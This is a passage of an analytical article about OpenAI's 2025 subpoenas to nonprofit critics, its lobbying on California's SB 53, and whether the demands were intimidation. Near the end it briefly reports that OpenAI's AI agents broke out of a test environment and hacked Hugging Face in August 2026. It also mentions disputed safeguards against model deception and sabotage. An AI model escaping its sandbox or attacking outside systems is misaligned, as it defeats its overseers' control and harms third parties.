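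OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test for a list of all Encode's funders, because its own request No. 4 was a narrower way to find out about Musk's money. The requests on governance and SB 53 covered drafts and strategy discussions much like those in Perry. Encode could also have argued that former OpenAI employees would stop talking to it if the company could read their messages. If anything, the nonprofits were in a stronger position than the campaign in Perry, which had chosen to join the lawsuit as a defendant, because they were not parties to the case against OpenAI.

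The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perry, though, protects only communications among the core group who planned the campaign's strategy and messages. It probably would not cover Calvin's emails to a legislator, and whether it would cover messages to an ally at another nonprofit is less clear. For both, irrelevance was the simpler objection. Perry also does not bind a federal judge in Oklahoma, where OpenAI's process server looked for Johnston, although the two Supreme Court decisions do. A judge applying all three decisions might well have allowed a narrow request about payments from Musk.

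### The August order

No judge is known to have ruled on a nonprofit's subpoena, but one did rule on OpenAI's closely related request to make Meta produce documents about the bid. In late August, Musk's lawyers objected that OpenAI already had such documents from him and xAI, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI asked the judge to reject those arguments.

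The judge sided with Musk and Meta. The court had previously allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company and his past plans for it. The judge, quoted by Field, wrote that the court was now reconsidering because of "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". Koenig reported on 29 August that further discovery on Musk's bid, and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, would have to wait.

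Both sides of the later argument about the nonprofits have reason to be careful in citing this order. Calvin fairly cited it as a judge chastising OpenAI for its behaviour in discovery generally. thezvi went further and told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI over its attempts to investigate links like Encode's, but neither Koenig nor Field reports that the judge considered any nonprofit's subpoena. The order also postponed the evidence about the bid rather than declaring it permanently irrelevant.

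The order still weakened OpenAI's position. The counterclaims centred on the bid, and if evidence about the bid itself had to wait, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify an urgent search through the files of groups with no known part in it. The requests to Encode about Meta and about offers to buy OpenAI covered much the same ground as the discovery the judge had stopped. OpenAI served Encode and the Midas Project before the order, and FLI on 2 October, about five weeks after it.

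The trial did not resolve whether Musk was behind any of the critics. Musk's claims failed because he sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). That finding does not settle whether he harassed OpenAI or paid others to do so. It is unclear what became of the counterclaims or whether any evidence at trial touched on the nonprofits' funding. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation have each denied any link to Musk, though not, as far as is known, under oath. When Kwon defended the subpoenas after discovery had closed, he cited no payment, message or meeting between Musk and any of the seven groups.

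## Whether the subpoenas were intimidation

A legal demand can intimidate people whether or not the sender intends it to. Calvin and Johnston accused OpenAI of intending to intimidate. OpenAI's internal messages about the subpoenas are not public, so the evidence on intent is circumstantial. There is more evidence about the effects, mostly from the people affected.

### The timing

OpenAI served Encode with a subpoena while SB 53 was before the legislature. It served the Midas Project ten weeks before the two attorneys general finished reviewing the restructuring. Johnston wrote that the company may have wanted to bury his group in paperwork during "the critical weeks" before the attorneys general decided.

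The lawsuit could also explain the timing of the subpoenas. OpenAI filed its counterclaims in April 2025 and discovery had closed by 10 October, so any subpoena about Musk's alleged campaign had to go out in those six months. The bill and both reviews were pending for nearly all of that time. FLI's subpoena arrived three days after Newsom signed SB 53, too late to affect the bill. The dates are therefore weak evidence of motive. The demand for Encode's communications about SB 53 is stronger evidence, because the lawsuit does not explain it and OpenAI had its own interest in the bill.

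### OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53

On 11 August, at about the time OpenAI served Encode, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified both ways. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had also committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for capabilities relevant to national security.

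Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name. He argued that California should avoid duplicating other governments' rules, that states lack the expertise and access to sensitive information needed for the best safety testing, and that Chinese developers would ignore state laws while their American competitors bore the burden of complying.

Calvin said the proposal would gut the bill by waiving its requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. If a developer had agreed to let the federal center test its models for hacking ability, Lehane's proposal might have required California to accept that agreement in place of both a published safety framework and a report if one of the models later caused a serious incident. Calvin's summary was a little too sweeping, since legislators could have defined a "safety-oriented agreement" strictly, and the EU code has demanding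 rules of its own. But Lehane asked California to give companies credit for signing and did not say what should happen to a company that signed and then broke its commitments.

In October, Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only "provided comments for harmonization with other standards." Lehane had indeed used the word harmonising, and his letter did not ask Newsom for a veto. Journalists have mostly described OpenAI's position differently. Field wrote that the company publicly fought the bill, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it lobbied against it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed, but its fuller account says only that the company did not support the bill until after Newsom had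 signed it. Kwon's description still seems too mild, because a company that asks to be excused from most of a bill's duties is opposing the bill as far as it applies to itself.

OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a post explaining it, and companies often lobby this way. The letter gives OpenAI a possible motive for wanting Encode's messages. The messages could have shown which legislators were wavering and which amendments the sponsors would accept. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI wanted them for that purpose.

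Lehane claimed that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53, and Calvin wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at the claim. Lehane also said the final version offered a clearer path to harmonising California's standards with federal ones. The bill had changed in ways that large developers would welcome. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million. It is unclear which of these, if any, OpenAI asked for.

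### The complaint against CANI

In July 2025, OpenAI also filed a complaint against CANI, one of the seven nonprofits. The complaint was separate from the lawsuit and went to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI had already tried to subpoena CANI, which supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring. In the complaint, O'Leary accused CANI of "multiple violations" of state law, and OpenAI alleged hidden ties to Musk. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

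The complaint gives some support to O'Leary's statement that the aim was transparency about funders. The Decoder reported that she told the San Francisco Standard the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when anyone asks who pays them, and she seems to have been sincere. Lawyers who see a link to Musk in a company named after Tesla Street are probably sincere in their suspicion too. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes a reply from Johnston to Kwon that may partly explain the suspicion. Johnston said the Midas Project had formed 19 months earlier, which would be around March 2024, close to the date of Musk's first lawsuit. The timing is a coincidence, but a suspicious company might well have noticed it.

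OpenAI could have been sincerely suspicious and still wanted to make its critics uncomfortable. O'Leary's explanation covers only the questions about money, not the demand for private messages about a bill. It also does not fit very well with the subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation, which had already denied any relationship with Musk. OpenAI did not have to take that denial on trust, but it could have checked it without demanding all the foundation's documents on OpenAI's governance. Bell thought the company was "trying to figure out what we're doing strategically."

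Some critics blamed Lehane personally. Calvin quoted someone who had worked with him on a campaign and told the New Yorker that its goal "was intimidation". A remark about another campaign is poor evidence about the subpoenas, and nothing public shows that Lehane had any part in them.

### Whether the lawyers went too far on their own

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, in posts that thezvi reproduces. He found it plausible that OpenAI had hired lawyers who use "scorched-earth tactics all the time" and had not supervised them closely. Lee had once received a freelance contract that would have made him pay the publication's legal bills if someone sued it over his article for almost any reason. The publication's lawyers had apparently suggested the clause and nobody had objected. He did not think this excused OpenAI, and said that in 20 years of covering such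 cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the phrase "scorched earth" was "extremely hyperbolic".

Some of the evidence fits Lee's explanation. The requests to different groups overlap heavily, as they would if lawyers had worked from a template. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what was going on. But a template does not explain the requests about legislation, which reportedly covered different bills for Encode and LASST. Outside lawyers could have chosen those bills without an executive's instruction, but it is hard to attribute the choice to carelessness.

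Kwon defended the subpoena as "a routine step in litigation", after which OpenAI could no longer easily disown the requests, whoever had drafted them. thezvi wrote that he would not have made much of the affair if Kwon had instead apologised for an overzealous lawyer.

His defence is weaker evidence of what anyone intended in August. OpenAI was still months from trial, and courts can penalise a party whose subpoenas impose an undue burden, so an apology could have helped the recipients recover their legal fees.

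Page, the former litigator, saw two possibilities, "a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation". A fishing expedition is a broad search in the hope of finding something useful. That would explain why OpenAI asked for so much with so little evidence of a link to Musk, even if it had no plan to frighten people. Page thought the subpoenas were "an effective tax on criticism" of OpenAI either way, because lawyers are expensive.

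OpenAI apparently did not ask a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but that does not settle whether they were intimidation. The company may have cared more about sending the demands than about getting answers, or its lawyers may have read the August order on Musk's bid and expected to lose.

### Criticism from people who knew the company

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the same day. "This doesn't seem great," he wrote, and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him on what was already public. He wrote that the company could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

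Achiam wrote that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is closer to Lee's explanation than to Calvin's. He did not accuse his colleagues of acting on a plan or claim to know how the subpoenas had come about. His criticism carries some weight mainly because he had a lot to lose and otherwise defended the company warmly.

Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work in a post but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". She was hardly neutral, given her history with Altman, and she was describing the company's policy work in general. Her post shows how a former insider saw the episode, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's leaders had decided.

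Achiam compared the episode to an earlier scandal over agreements that threatened the equity of former employees who criticised OpenAI. The company admitted that mistake and corrected it after Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those employees, spoke out. After the 2025 subpoenas, by contrast, OpenAI does not appear to have apologised, withdrawn any of the requests or announced a new policy on subpoenas to nonprofits. There is also no public sign that legislators or either attorney general took the matter up.

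OpenAI's position on SB 53 did change. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California for establishing "the core disclosure framework" that other states had built on. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. The Next Web reported that Calvin welcomed the request but called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. In 2025 OpenAI had itself warned that young companies often could not absorb the costs of such rules.

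### What the subpoenas cost

Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $20,000 bill would have been more than a quarter of that income. Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, said that searching a group's records and answering in detail would be "quite expensive", and that asking a court to quash the subpoena would cost just as much.

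He also said that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. If OpenAI only wanted information, it gained nothing from the nonprofits' expenses, and a company worth about $500 billion could easily have afforded to pay them. But litigants do not usually make such offers, so OpenAI's failure to make one is not strong evidence of malice.

Johnston said that he tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. This is his own account, and Landymore attributes the refusals to news coverage of the case, some of which Johnston had helped to generate. Insurers are also wary of anyone who already has a legal dispute. But the Midas Project would not have had this dispute if OpenAI had not subpoenaed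 it, and a watchdog that publishes accusations against large companies needs legal insurance.

The demands also put confidential sources at risk. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people who had talked to Encode about a whistleblower bill probably included current and former OpenAI employees, who would not want the company reading their messages. No source is known to have been exposed, and Encode and the Midas Project both resisted the demands. Even so, anyone deciding whether to talk to either group now has to consider that OpenAI might ask for the conversation. People rarely announce that they have decided to keep quiet, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

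The subpoenas also caused strain. Calvin called this the most stressful period of his professional life, and Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that the company had his address. Bell, by contrast, complained to Field that the subpoenas were "a bit of a distraction technique", because people ended up discussing them instead of the restructuring.

### What the critics did next

The recipients continued to criticize OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53, in what could have become the first test of the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Its published safety framework required special safeguards for such models, including against deception and sabotage, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to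 have put them in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Calvin said publicly that it did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

According to Ballotpedia, CANI proposed a California ballot initiative to create a state board that could reverse nonprofit conversions, including OpenAI's. The Economic Security Project (2026) announced that in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the San Francisco Foundation, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI in light of evidence from the Musk trial.

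The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) lists the subpoenas and the foundation's close ties to the company among the things that had unsettled other nonprofits. Advocates feared that the hints about Musk would damage their credibility. Robert Ross, who had served on a commission that OpenAI set up to advise it on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing". But the article does not identify any group that stopped criticising OpenAI because of the subpoenas. One member of the coalition, PICO California, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, said the grant came with no special limits on advocacy, and planned to stay in the coalition.

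These examples are biased because groups that carry on are easier to find than groups that never start a campaign. Johnston wrote that the subpoena might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, said that OpenAI had pressured him into withdrawing two ballot measures he had filed to regulate AI companies. He also said that he had written them himself, with legal help from chatbots. He dropped the measures in early 2026 after it emerged that his stepbrother was a senior employee of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Oldham was not among the known recipients of the 2025 subpoenas.
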